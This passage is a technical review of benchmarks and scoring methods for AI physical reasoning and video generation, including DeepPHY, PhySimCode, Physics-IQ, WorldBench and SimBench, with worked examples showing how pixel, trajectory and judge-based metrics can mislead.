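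Lin and colleagues suggest that models do worse on longer sequences because effects persist and overlap, which may let errors accumulate. But if GPT-6.1 Sol had an independent 84% chance of getting each operation right, it would get all six right only about 34% of the time. Its actual score is twice that, so its errors must cluster in particular sequences or devices, while it handles others reliably. In a separate comparison on the six-operation questions, more reasoning raised its score from 59.5% to 74%. The score rose from 40% to 100% on a device with driven pendulums, but fell from 70% to 50% on one that shows stress in transparent material through coloured patterns. The changes for individual devices are uncertain because each device had only ten sequences.

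QuantiPhy tests how well models make numerical estimates from video. The model gets one known quantity, such as the diameter of a ball, to supply the length scale that video lacks. If a ball 7 cm across takes up 35 pixels, each pixel represents 0.2 cm. If the ball moves 300 pixels in half a second, it has travelled 60 cm at 1.2 m/s. The grading depends on the size of the error, so a model gets little credit for getting only the direction of motion right.

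A model might skip the measurement and give a typical speed for that kind of object. Ehsan Adeli, QuantiPhy's senior author, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well and That's a Roadblock to Autonomy* that models so far rely heavily on memorised facts instead of reasoning from the input. Wizwand's February 2026 list, *Physical Perception on QuantiPhy*, gives scores of 48.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32.6 for GPT-5. Both models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

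### Acting in a simulator

In control tasks, a model has to find an action that produces a required result, and it usually gets several attempts. *DeepPHY*, by Xu, Bu and colleagues, combines six existing physics games and simulators. In a task from one of them, PHYRE, the model has to make a green ball touch a blue ball by adding a single red ball to the scene. It picks one of 25 grid cells and one of five sizes for the red ball, which makes 125 possible moves. The simulator then runs, and if the green ball misses, the model sees the result and tries again, up to ten times.

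Xu and colleagues simplified the controls because models do not reliably give exact coordinates and forces. They also labelled the movable parts in most games so that finding them would not be the main difficulty. The table compares the best model with random moves and, where available, a human player. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Game or simulator | Goal | Random moves | Best model | Human |
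|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | make two balls touch by adding a third | 7.6% | 23.1% | not given |
| I-PHYRE | remove blocks at the right moments so that balls fall into a pit | 62.5% | 81.7% | not given |
| Pooltool | pot the 9-ball | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Angry Birds | hit all the pigs with a limited number of birds | 17.6% | 41.2% | 64.7% |
| Cut the Rope | cut ropes and use props to deliver a sweet | 11.4% | 26.1% | 41.4% |

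The score of 81.7% on I-PHYRE is weak evidence of planning, because a random player also solves most of the tasks within ten attempts. The perfect score on Pooltool is misleading because GPT-4o-mini simply hit the ball as hard as possible along the most direct path to a pocket and, since the simulation had no randomness, could repeat any shot that happened to work. Xu and colleagues found that no model used the physics of the game to plan, for instance by using spin to position the cue ball for the next shot.

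In PHYRE, o3 solved 2.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 23.1% within ten attempts. If all tasks were equally hard, ten independent attempts with a 2.9% chance each would succeed about 25% of the time, so the model seems to have learned little from its failures. In Angry Birds and Cut the Rope, most failures came from bad timing or the wrong order of actions, such as cutting a rope before the sweet had gained enough speed.

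Xu and colleagues also had models predict the effect of each action before taking it. This helped on some simple tasks but often hurt on harder ones. Some models described the desired outcome correctly but still chose an action that didn't produce it.

Differences between conditions can be largely noise, as results from the sixth simulator, Kinetix, show. In Kinetix, the model controls motors and thrusters. Xu and colleagues report that labels on the picture helped models with easy tasks and sometimes distracted them in hard ones. But on tasks of medium difficulty, the random player, which doesn't look at the picture, succeeded 31% of the time without labels and 40% with them. Chance alone evidently produces differences of nine points, as large as many of those between models.

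In *PhysMent*, Chan, Jha and colleagues test whether models can find things out by experiment. The benchmark has 105 scenes in the MuJoCo physics engine. Before answering, a model can apply forces, read the state of objects, advance time and change the scene. Seven models scored between 25% and 67%. They scored up to 80% on qualitative questions about a single concept, but most scored below 30% on the hardest single-concept questions, which require precise measurements over several steps.

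Chan and colleagues attribute the failures to answering too early, exploring inefficiently and using the simulator's feedback inconsistently, rather than to gaps in the models' concepts. For example, suppose a model has to find the mass of a block. It pushes the block with 2 N for half a second and reads a speed of 0.25 m/s. On a frictionless floor, the mass would be 4 kg, but a 2 kg block with 1 N of friction would reach the same speed. A second push with 3 N for the same time would distinguish the two cases, because the heavier block would reach 0.375 m/s and the lighter one 0.5 m/s. A model that answers after the first push may understand Newton's second law and still answer 4 kg when the mass is 2 kg.

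### From correct prediction to understanding

These benchmarks also show several ways a model can answer correctly without understanding the motion. The simplest is to guess from the wording of the question. *ChronoPhyBench* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by asking multiple-choice questions about real videos in three ways. Models got the video with an accurate text, the text alone, or the video with a text that contradicted it, for example by saying that a train moved in the wrong direction.

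| Model | Video and accurate text | Text only | Video and misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.4% | 93.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 90.0% | 48.6% |

Models can answer nearly all the ordinary questions correctly with or without the video, so these questions barely test whether a model can follow motion. Zhu and colleagues conclude that leading closed models often bypass visual reasoning. The results for GPT-5.4, the only closed model in this comparison, don't really support that conclusion. It can guess the answer without the video, but when the video contradicts the text, it usually follows the video. The two Qwen models rely on the text much more.

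Other tasks in the same benchmark are harder to get right by guessing. The model is given the start of an event and either picks the next frame from several options or puts shuffled later frames in order. GPT-5.4 chose the right frame out of six only 37.5% of the time and ordered four frames correctly only 16% of the time, while guessing would score 17% and 4%. GPT-5.5 reached 70.5% and 40.5%. Some errors have more to do with timing than with physical laws. In one example, a hairdryer starts blowing on a piece of paper, and the correct next frame shows the paper beginning to flutter. A model chose the frame in which the paper had already blown far away, which happens later. Models were also given just eight frames per clip, which makes fast motion difficult to follow.

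Training can also produce high scores that don't carry over to closely related tasks. A common view in psychology is that people learn physics by handling things and seeing what happens. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same applies to vision-language models in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pictures of block towers in two ways. In one, the model proposed how far to move a block and received a reward that depended on how stable and well centred the result was. In the other, it learned from examples of the best move.

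Both methods worked almost perfectly on their intended task. A model that had learned to centre a misplaced block on top of a tower earned an average reward of 20 out of 20 on new pictures. In a second test, the block lay on the floor beside the tower, and the model again had to move it sideways to the centre, but over a larger distance. The average reward fell to slightly below zero with either method. Models trained to judge stability were right about 95% of the time on simulated towers but only about 60% of the time on photographs of real ones.

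The model apparently had the information it needed, because Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could read both the stability of the tower and the position of the top block from its internal activity, even before training. But a few pixels in the right place can reveal whether one of these simulated towers is stable, so this doesn't prove that the model represented stability itself. The interaction was also limited, because in the main version the model received a reward but never saw where the block ended up. A version with pictures of the results of earlier moves didn't transfer either. All the models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones might behave differently.

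CaveBench also shows how comparing scores can mislead. Training on 9,000 sequences from the same 20 devices raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on questions about one operation from 24% to as much as 87%, slightly above GPT-6.1 Sol's 84%. On questions about six operations, the trained model reached only 32%, less than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's score. The one-operation results alone would suggest that the two models understood the devices equally well.

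Even excellent predictions of a whole path don't show that a model has learned the law behind it. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well but did not recover Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. This is possible because a planet orbiting a single star retraces the same ellipse, so a model can predict its position by continuing the curve, without representing any force.

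The difference would appear if the star's mass suddenly doubled. Under Newton's law, a planet on a circular orbit would move onto an ellipse whose closest point to the star is a third of its original distance. A model that had only learned to continue the curve would keep the planet on its old circle.

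## Comparing a generated simulation with a reference

A comparison with a reference can use pixels, features that a neural network extracts from the images, the paths of objects, or physical quantities such as gravity and friction. Pixels are the easiest to compare but have the least to do with physics, and the reverse is true of physical quantities.

### Pixels and learned image features

A pixel comparison takes two videos of the same size and length and compares them frame by frame. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference in brightness or colour over all *n* pixels:

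MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Two related measures are PSNR, which puts the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale, and SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. In a pixel comparison, once a ball no longer overlaps the ball in the reference, moving it further away doesn't change the MSE.

Learned features are less sensitive to exact positions. A network such as CLIP or DINO turns each frame into a vector, a long list of numbers. The similarity of two frames is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. LPIPS also compares network features, but it measures distance and is designed to match human judgements of how alike two images look. Fréchet Video Distance compares the feature statistics of whole sets of videos, so it can't grade a single output.

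*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) rejects PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and Fréchet Video Distance as tests of physics because none of them measures whether the motion is correct. CLIP and DINO have the same problem when they compare single frames, because a single frame doesn't show speed.

### Trajectories, and the scores of the three balls

A trajectory comparison locates each object in every frame, then averages the distance between its position and the correct one. A program that exposes its state gives the exact positions, but for a video, a tracking model has to estimate them.

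The table compares how the three balls dropped from 1 m and a video with no ball score on these measures over the first two seconds. Output A is the reference, B wrongly falls at constant speed, and C is a correct simulation of a bouncier ball. The scores assume a black ball 10 cm across on a white background.

| Measure | Perfect match | B (wrong) | C (correct) | No ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels that differ, in ball areas | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
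| Overlap of the two balls, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average distance between the balls | 0 | 4 cm | 15 cm | none |
| Acceleration while falling, in m/s² | 9.81 | 0 | 9.81 | none |
| Coefficient of restitution | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | none |

By the first three measures, B is much better than C. Compared pixel by pixel, even the empty video scores better than C, because a ball in the wrong place produces errors both where it should be and where it is. Comparing learned features would hardly distinguish A, B and C, since nearly every frame shows the same ball against the same background.

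Only comparing the physical quantities shows that B is the wrong one, and even this penalises C slightly. C's restitution is 12.5% higher than A's, so C would pass with a tolerance of 20%, but an equally valid ball with a restitution of 0.6 would fail.

Some graders first align the two videos in time, so that a late start doesn't ruin the score. One method, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses parts of a video until its frames match the reference as well as possible. For B, this would hide the error that the grader should find. B's ball passes through the same heights as A's in the same order, so unlimited stretching makes the two falls identical.

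### Rebuilding a video as code

A reference is fairer when the task is to reproduce it. Liang, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *VisPhyWorld*, published in February 2026, had models rebuild short videos as programs. The benchmark has 209 scenes of balls, blocks, ramps and containers, in two or three dimensions. Each goes through the same steps:

1. The model gets an early frame and a later one, typically the first and the tenth. It may also get a list of the objects in the first frame, which GPT-5.2 produces.
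2. It describes the motion in words, lists the objects with their positions and estimated properties, and writes a program that simulates the scene.
3. The researchers' software runs the program with a fixed time step and camera. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and one more attempt.
4. The software compares the resulting video with the original.

The comparison uses five groups of measures: pixel and perceived similarity, learned features, agreement between the model's description and the video, optical flow, and a score from 1 to 10 given by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Optical flow estimates how far and in which direction each pixel's content moves between frames. The flow error is the average length of the difference between the two videos' flow vectors.

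The programs produced a valid video in 97.7% of cases, averaged over five models and two graphics libraries, Three.js and P5.js. Valid means only that the model's own program ran and produced a non-empty clip. The table shows selected results, all for models from 2025.

| Method | LPIPS (lower is better) | DINO (higher is better) | Flow error (lower is better) | Judge, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
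| Gemini 3 Pro, Three.js | 0.14 | 0.84 | 36.2 | 3.80 |
| GPT-5, Three.js | 0.17 | 0.86 | 33.6 | 3.50 |
| GPT-5, P5.js | 0.29 | 0.76 | 34.3 | 3.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus, P5.js | 0.55 | 0.55 | 20.8 | 1.46 |
| Veo 3.1, a video generator | 0.21 | 0.88 | 32.7 | 2.62 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the best LPIPS score, Veo has the best DINO score, and Qwen3-VL-Plus with P5.js has the best flow error but the worst score on the other three measures. Qwen's low flow error has the same cause as the empty video's good pixel score. In one scene, Qwen3-VL-Plus produced static or empty output and got a flow error of 121.3, almost the same as the 118.7 for a GPT-5 simulation that the judge gave full marks. Liang and colleagues therefore count a result as evidence of physical understanding only if the flow error is low and the judge's score is high.

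Liang and colleagues also tried SVG and Manim, two tools that draw and animate but have no physics engine. Objects often stayed still or sank into each other with these tools, and moved more plausibly in programs that combined Three.js or P5.js with a physics engine. The researchers conclude that models can't consistently apply Newtonian dynamics without a solver. The evidence is thin, because they show example videos for SVG and Manim but no scores. If the engine handles gravity, contact and friction, a good video in the main results mostly shows that the model placed the objects correctly and chose reasonable parameter values.

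The scores can be used to compare Three.js with P5.js, both of which had physics. For GPT-5, switching from P5.js to Three.js reduced LPIPS by about 40%, but the flow error and the judge's score hardly changed. So a large improvement in image similarity can come from the way a library draws the scene.

### Recovering laws and parameters from video

*PhySimCode* (Kundu, Gupta and colleagues, October 2026) separates knowing physics from seeing it in a video. The benchmark has 162 experiments, such as pendulums, billiard breaks and a spinning disk that sheds cubes from its rim. Of these, 87 are two-dimensional simulations that solve the equations of motion directly, and 75 are three-dimensional scenes in PyBullet. Randomly varying the parameters produces 160,614 videos, each with its source code, parameter values and a written analysis of the physics. The test uses 2,430 videos, 15 per experiment.

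The model gets the video at ten frames per second, the name of the simulation software and a general code template. It has to write an analysis that gives the laws and parameter values, then a Python program that reproduces the video. The template is meant to keep the model from losing marks because it doesn't know the software.

Three language models graded the stated laws twice on a scale from 1 to 5, once for whether the laws are correct regardless of what the video shows and once for whether they match the laws in the reference analysis. Four human experts also watched 100 of each model's videos and rated how well the physics matched the original. The table shows five of the ten models.

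| Model | Laws correct, 1–5 | Laws match video, 1–5 | Parameters recovered | Programs run without error | Physics matches (human), 1–5 | DINOv2 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.33 | 2.26 | 7.7% | 98.8% | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.70 | 2.47 | 7.1% | 92.8% | 2.40 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.66 | 2.34 | 6.1% | 58.7% | 2.86 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.93 | 1.90 | 4.0% | 39.6% | 1.80 | 0.45 |
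| Pixtral 12B | 4.50 | 1.51 | 3.3% | 42.6% | 1.13 | 0.45 |

Across all ten models, the first grade ranged from 4.27 to 4.93 and the second from 1.51 to 2.47. The gap is real, but a high first grade is very easy to get. A model that wrote *F* = *ma* for every video would do well, and the small model Gemma 3 12B has the highest first grade. The high first grades show that the models rarely state false laws, but not that they know which laws matter.

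A parameter counts as recovered if the model names it and gives a value within 20% of the true one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest recovery rate, 7.7%. On average, it named 46% of a video's parameters, and 18.5% of the values it gave for them were accurate enough to count. GLM-4.1V-9B, a much smaller model, did slightly better on values (19.9%) but named far fewer parameters.

Whether a model gets a single parameter right isn't strong evidence of how well it infers parameters from video. If restitution varies evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, a model that always answers 0.7 without watching the video will be within 20% of the true value almost three quarters of the time. Other parameters may be impossible to recover from the video. For example, without air resistance, the mass of a ball bouncing on a fixed floor doesn't affect its motion. The highest achievable score may therefore be well below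 100%.

Kundu and colleagues also used CodeBLEU, which compares the text and structure of two programs. All ten models scored between 0.19 and 0.24, even though the share of their programs that ran without error ranged from 40% to 99%. They caution that the measure is partly unreliable because different code can simulate the same process.

Because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the reference programs, the benchmark could have favoured Claude models. To test this, Kundu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rebuild 75 samples and compared eight models on both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked third in parameter recovery with Claude's references and first with GPT's, the opposite of what favouritism would produce.

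### Image similarity and human ratings

The human ratings in PhySimCode show that image similarity is a poor guide to whether the physics in a single video matches the reference. Two feature measures, DINOv2 and VideoCLIP, agreed closely with each other but poorly with the experts' ratings of the physics. Their scores were also much more lenient than the experts'. For all ten models, the experts rated the match in appearance higher than the match in physics.

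DINOv2 similarity and the experts' physics ratings agree better when averaged for each model. The rank correlation between the two averages across the ten models is about 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The main exception is Gemma, which ranks last by similarity and fifth by physics. Feature similarity may therefore be good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, since models that are better at matching the reference's features also tend to be better at physics, but it is a bad way to grade a single output.

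The experts also rated whether each generated video was physically plausible, regardless of whether it matched the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.96 on plausibility and 2.86 on matching the physics, and Qwen3-VL-30B scored 3.16 and 1.88. Many programs evidently simulated a plausible process other than the one in the original video. Marking them down is fair here because the model was told to reproduce that video.

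A small test with newer models shows the difference between appearance and physics more clearly. Kundu and colleagues picked ten hard videos with 77 parameters in total.

| Model | Laws match video, 1–5 | DINOv2 similarity | Parameters recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.00 | 0.86 | 14 of 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.67 | 0.86 | 10 of 77 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2.40 | 0.78 | 7 of 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.80 | 0.90 | 4 of 77 |
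| Best of the ten older models | 1.96 | 0.80 | 5 of 77 |

Every program by the four newer models ran and produced a video, and all four models inferred laws better than the older models did. GPT-6 Astra's videos looked most like the originals, but it recovered the fewest parameters of the four, no more than several older models did. With only ten videos, one or two answers can change these figures a lot, so the order of the four is uncertain. The improvement in inferring laws is more convincing because all four models show it.

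### Comparing generated video with filmed experiments

A video generator has no program or parameter list to inspect, so the reference has to be another video. For Physics-IQ, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments in solid mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism. One used a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Three cameras recorded each experiment twice, making 396 eight-second videos. The generator gets the first three seconds, or just the last frame of them, usually with a text description, and has to produce the remaining five seconds.

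Software marks the pixels that change noticeably from frame to frame, which gives a map of where things move. Three of the four measures compare these maps by intersection over union (IoU), the area that both maps mark divided by the area that at least one of them marks:

- **Spatial IoU** combines all frames into one map, so it measures where anything moved at any time.
- **Spatiotemporal IoU** compares the maps frame by frame, so timing counts too.
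- **Weighted spatial IoU** also takes into account how much movement there was at each place.
- **MSE** compares the pixels themselves.

Spatial IoU would give A, B and C the same perfect score, because all three balls move through the same vertical strip. Spatiotemporal IoU would give them different scores but rank them in the wrong order.

The second take sets a realistic ceiling. Two recordings of the same experiment had an average spatial IoU of 0.68, because small differences in friction or release change the outcome. Motamed and colleagues scaled the score so that a generator would get 100 if its videos were as close to the first take as the second take is. The best generator in January 2025, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. The score measures average closeness, not the percentage of experiments that came out right.

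The second take accounts for chance variation but not for other valid interpretations of the prompt, since both takes use the same ball on the same table. One original prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate the ball's speed. The filmed ball hit the duck. In one generated video, the ball stopped before reaching the duck, as a slow ball might well do.

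### What Physics-IQ Verified changed

In *Physics-IQ Verified* (June 2026), Rädsch, Asano and colleagues checked the benchmark and made three changes. First, they rewrote the prompts. The descriptions of 69 of the 198 reference videos had been unclear or wrong. The new prompt for the tennis ball describes the ball hitting the duck. They also added a request for a fixed camera to every prompt, worded to suit each generator.

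Second, they removed irrelevant movement from 59 reference videos, such as the turning of an apparatus, so that a generator no longer gains or loses points for it. Third, they calculate a score for each video before averaging. If *v* is the generator's result on a measure and *r* is the result of the second take, the score for one video is

¼ × (*v*/*r* for each of the three IoU measures, added together, + *r*/*v* for MSE),

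with each ratio capped at 1. This gives every experiment its own ceiling. It also makes MSE count for much more. The original score simply subtracted the difference in MSE, which was usually tiny. VideoPoet's average MSE was 0.010 and the second take's was 0.002, so the difference cost it less than one point out of 100. Under the new formula, the same two values would earn only 5 of the 25 points available for MSE.

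| Generator | Original score | Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first to third place and P-Video from fourth to last. The new formula alone didn't change the ranking, so the changes came from the prompts and the cleaned references. Sora 2's original score doubled to 25.3 with the new prompts alone, largely because they reduced unwanted camera movement. When the camera moves, nearly every pixel changes, so all four measures get worse even if the physics is perfect.

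Sora 2's score with the original prompts also fell, from 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 to 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. The model's grasp of physics is unlikely to have worsened that much in two months. Something about the service probably changed, but we can't tell from the scores whether the drop had anything to do with physics.

This also weakens one of the best-known conclusions from Physics-IQ, that realistic appearance and physical understanding are unrelated. Gemini 1.5 Pro was worst at distinguishing the first Sora's videos from real ones, yet Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0. But Motamed and colleagues note that Sora's videos often cut to another view, and they expected its score to rise substantially if the camera stayed still. The comparison also included only eight generators, too few to show that the two qualities are unrelated.

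In the benchmark's standings on 16 September 2026, the highest verified score among the 17 models compared was 45.5, by the video generator that *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) describes. Generated videos are therefore still much further from the first take than the second take is, but it is unclear how much of that distance comes from bad physics. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can still penalise an outcome that is physically plausible but different from the filmed one.

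### Testing for known constants and materials

*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines an ordinary reference comparison with a test of physical quantities. For the comparison, a generator continues a short clip, a tracking model outlines each object in the result, and the score is the overlap between these outlines and the correct ones.

Fifty people also rated generated videos. Overlap correlated with their ratings at 0.85 for quality of motion and 0.77 for realism, far better agreement than PhySimCode found for image features. One likely reason is that overlap measures only the objects' outlines, not the rest of the picture. Another is that the researchers designed the scenes to develop in only one way, and a clip that already shows motion determines more of what follows than a still frame does. However, overlap also depends on the length of the video. One version of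 Nvidia's Cosmos generator averaged 0.45 over 33 frames and 0.26 over 121, because small errors had more time to grow.

The second part of WorldBench measures gravity, friction or viscosity in the generated video and compares the result with the known value, so the generated path doesn't have to match a reference path. A checkerboard in the background supplies the length scale, and objects move in a plane parallel to the camera so that perspective doesn't distort their paths.

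For gravity, the software tracks a falling object and fits a quadratic curve to its height over time, which gives the acceleration. For friction, a steel block slides down a ramp at a known angle *θ*. If its acceleration is *a*, the coefficient of friction is

μ = (*g* sin *θ* − *a*) / (*g* cos *θ*).

A block that accelerates at 2 m/s² down a 30° ramp, for example, has a coefficient of about 0.34, which is reasonable for wood. For viscosity, a steel ball sinks through glycerine, corn syrup or honey until its speed is constant. The thicker the liquid, the lower that speed:

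η = 2*r*²(*ρ*ₛ − *ρ*_f)*g* / (9*v*),

where *r* is the ball's radius, *ρ*ₛ and *ρ*_f are the densities of the ball and the liquid, and *v* is the constant speed.

On real footage, the method measured gravity as 9.78 m/s² and the viscosity of honey as 13.8 pascal-seconds, against a true value of 14.1. These measurements are accurate enough to attribute large errors to the generators. The table shows free-fall results, with standard deviations across videos, for generators that continue a real or simulated clip.

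| Generator | Real footage, m/s² | Simulated footage, m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-2, 2B | 8.9 ± 4.8 | 4.3 ± 5.1 |
| Cosmos-2, 14B | 8.4 ± 3.5 | 4.2 ± 6.7 |
| Cosmos-2.5, 2B | 4.8 ± 4.5 | 10.5 ± 3.9 |

An average close to 9.81 m/s² can be misleading because gravity in individual videos may be far from it. If the results for the smaller Cosmos-2 follow a bell curve, gravity is within 1 m/s² of the correct value in only about one video in six. Both versions of Cosmos-2 produce about half as much gravity in simulated scenes as in real ones, and Cosmos-2.5 produces about twice as much. These figures don't support Upadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that generators do about equally well on real and simulated footage. Generators that start from a single image mostly did worse, with gravity sometimes near zero, partly because a still image can't show whether an object is already moving.

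Upadhyay and colleagues also checked whether generators rank materials correctly, for instance by giving rubber more friction than plastic. Most did so reliably, but with liquids they were close to chance, and a ball sank through honey about as fast as through glycerine. Generators tended to treat extreme materials as average ones, and gave plastic too much friction. Some of that excess friction may be an error in gravity. The friction formula assumes that *g* is correct, so if a block slides without friction down a 30° ramp under half of Earth's gravity, it gives a coefficient of 0.29 instead of 0.

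A gravity test classifies all three balls correctly, but it measures only acceleration. It would miss the error if a ball fell at exactly 9.81 m/s² and then passed through the floor.

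## Overall scores and pairwise preferences

Output C loses marks against a reference only because its ball is bouncier than A's. A judge who knows how balls behave can accept both without a reference. The judge can be a person or a model. In the simplest scheme, the judge gives each output a single number, the overall score. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two outputs, and the choices from many pairs produce a ranking.

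### A 0-to-5 scale for motion

In *Envision*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) had 15 image generators produce four-picture sequences of events, such as a white billiard ball rolling into a red one. GPT-4o graded every sequence from 0 to 5 on nine qualities. One of them, "dynamics and interactivity", covers paths of motion, forces, collisions and the behaviour of fluids and solids.

The ends of the scale are clear, with 0 for completely unrealistic motion and 5 for motion that looks exactly like real motion. The grades in between are vague. Interactions with "noticeable flaws" get a 2 and those with "minor flaws" get a 3, but Envision's general scale puts noticeable errors at 3. A 4 requires "sophisticated" trajectories, although the correct path of a falling ball is simple.

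Output B could get almost any grade on this scale. Its ball lands at the right time and rises to a believable height, which fits a 2 or a 3, and a viewer who doesn't notice that the ball moves at constant speed might give it a 5. But the ball gains energy when it bounces, and impossible force interactions can justify a 0. Envision's format would give the judge even less information, because four pictures of A would look identical to four pictures of B with the ball at the same heights.

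Tian and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each sequence five times. Repeating the grading reduces random variation but doesn't clarify the difference between a 2 and a 3. They chose GPT-4o as the judge because its grades agreed well with those of five experts. However, GPT-4o, which came first in the benchmark, had also generated all the pictures in that check, so the check can't show whether it grades other generators' pictures as fairly as its own.

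Grading several qualities separately can show differences that a single grade for the whole sequence would hide. On the physics tasks, for example, all 15 generators scored at least 19 points higher for artistic quality than for dynamics on a 100-point scale.

### Ratings of physical common sense

For *VideoPhy-2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected overall human ratings of generated videos showing 197 kinds of action, such as juggling or throwing a javelin. Three raters graded the physical common sense of each clip from 1 (numerous violations of basic physical laws) to 5 (none). They didn't see the prompt, so a clip couldn't lose marks for showing the wrong event. Raters graded how well each clip matched its prompt in a separate task.

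The raters agreed 75% to 80% of the time, a figure that apparently isn't corrected for chance. The final grade is the average of the three ratings, rounded to a whole number, and a 4 counts as a pass. Averaging can hide an error that only one rater notices. If two raters give output B a 5 and the third notices the constant speed and gives it a 2, the average is 4 and B passes.

The best generator, Wan2.1-14B, scored at least 4 on both physics and prompt match in 32.6% of its clips. All the generators date from early 2025 or earlier.

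Bansal and colleagues also trained a model, VideoPhy-2-AutoEval, to predict the human ratings. On new prompts, its physics scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the human ones, compared with 0.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even the higher correlation is weak, since it accounts for only about 14% of the variation in human ratings.

The trained scorer did worse on another set of videos, where its scores had a correlation of 0.23 with human physics scores, according to *PhyRubric* (November 2026). *PhyRubric* also reports that open models without special training would score a random passing video above a random failing one 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) reports a higher correlation for the trained scorer, 0.35, but with human ratings of how well a video matched its prompt overall, not physics alone.

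Like raw agreement, accuracy can look good just because one grade is very common. *VideoScore2* (2025) lists results for many scorers on the VideoPhy-2 test set. Q-Insight, an image scorer, gave the same physics grade as the human raters 33% of the time, compared with 26% for UnifiedReward. But Q-Insight's correlation with the ratings was only 0.05, while UnifiedReward's was 0.23.

### SimBench and simulation code

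*SimBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of giving simulation code overall scores. The tested models write programs for the Chrono physics engine that simulate 34 systems, from a pendulum to a Mars rover. Each system has three tasks: building a simulation from a vague request, correcting and changing a supplied program, and extending it. A judge model grades each program by reading its code, without any output from running it.

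In the fullest version, the judge gets the model's program, an expert's program for the same task and an excerpt from Chrono's documentation. It then deducts points from 100 under fixed rules.

| Category | Points | Example of a deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 40 | 15 for each essential component missing |
| Correctness | 30 | 15 for misusing a Chrono function in a way that changes the behaviour, 10 for a logical error |
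| Code quality | 10 | 5 for too few comments |
| Efficiency | 10 | 5 for each redundant calculation |
| Error handling | 5 | 5 for having none |
| Visualisation | 5 | 3 to 5 for an incorrect setup |

These rules make a score easier to explain than a bare grade, but they give physics little weight. If the constant speed in output B counts as one logical error, B's program loses 10 points and scores 90, while a correct program with no comments, error handling or visualisation loses at least 25 points.

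To calibrate the judge, Wang, Zhang and colleagues wrote five faulty versions of each of five expert programs. They revised the judge's instructions until it ranked a few models in the same order as the experts and made no systematic mistakes on faulty programs they had held back. They then compared its scores with Pass@1, here the share of programs that Chrono experts accepted as working. The rank correlation was 0.69 when the judge had the reference and documentation, and 0.57 when it had only the reference. Checking only whether Python could parse the program gave 0.49.

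Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe these as correlations over 1,938 individual programs, but correlating the published averages for the 19 models gives the same 0.69. This is good evidence that the judge ranks models sensibly, but weak evidence that it can grade a single program.

The judge is much less reliable without a reference. With only the documentation, it ranked GPT-4o second of the 19 models, although the experts accepted just 2% of GPT-4o's programs, the lowest share. The model averages imply a correlation of only about 0.26 between the judge's scores and the experts' results. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with a measure of text overlap between the program and the expert's version, so it seems to have rewarded code that looked like Chrono code. The more reliable judge needs a reference, though, and its rules deduct points for departures from that reference, so output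 C would lose points if A were the expert's program.

Judges also differ in strictness. Three small GPT models applied the same rules to the same programs and gave average scores of 39.1, 36.0 and 32.3. A score of 36 is below average from the most lenient judge and above average from the strictest, so scores from different judges can't be compared directly. Scores from one judge can still be used to compare the tested models, because all three judges ranked them similarly, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.91.

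The revised version of SimBench covers 33 models, the newest from 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score, 49. On average, scores rose by 29 points between the first task and the second. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models using existing code well. Part of the increase must come from the supplied program, which already contains many components that earn points for completeness. Later benchmarks such as SimuScene and VisPhyWorld run the generated program and have a judge assess the resulting video.

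### How votes become ratings

The usual way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a rating *θ*. The probability that *i* beats *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ)).

Equal ratings give a probability of 50%, and the difference between two ratings is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning.

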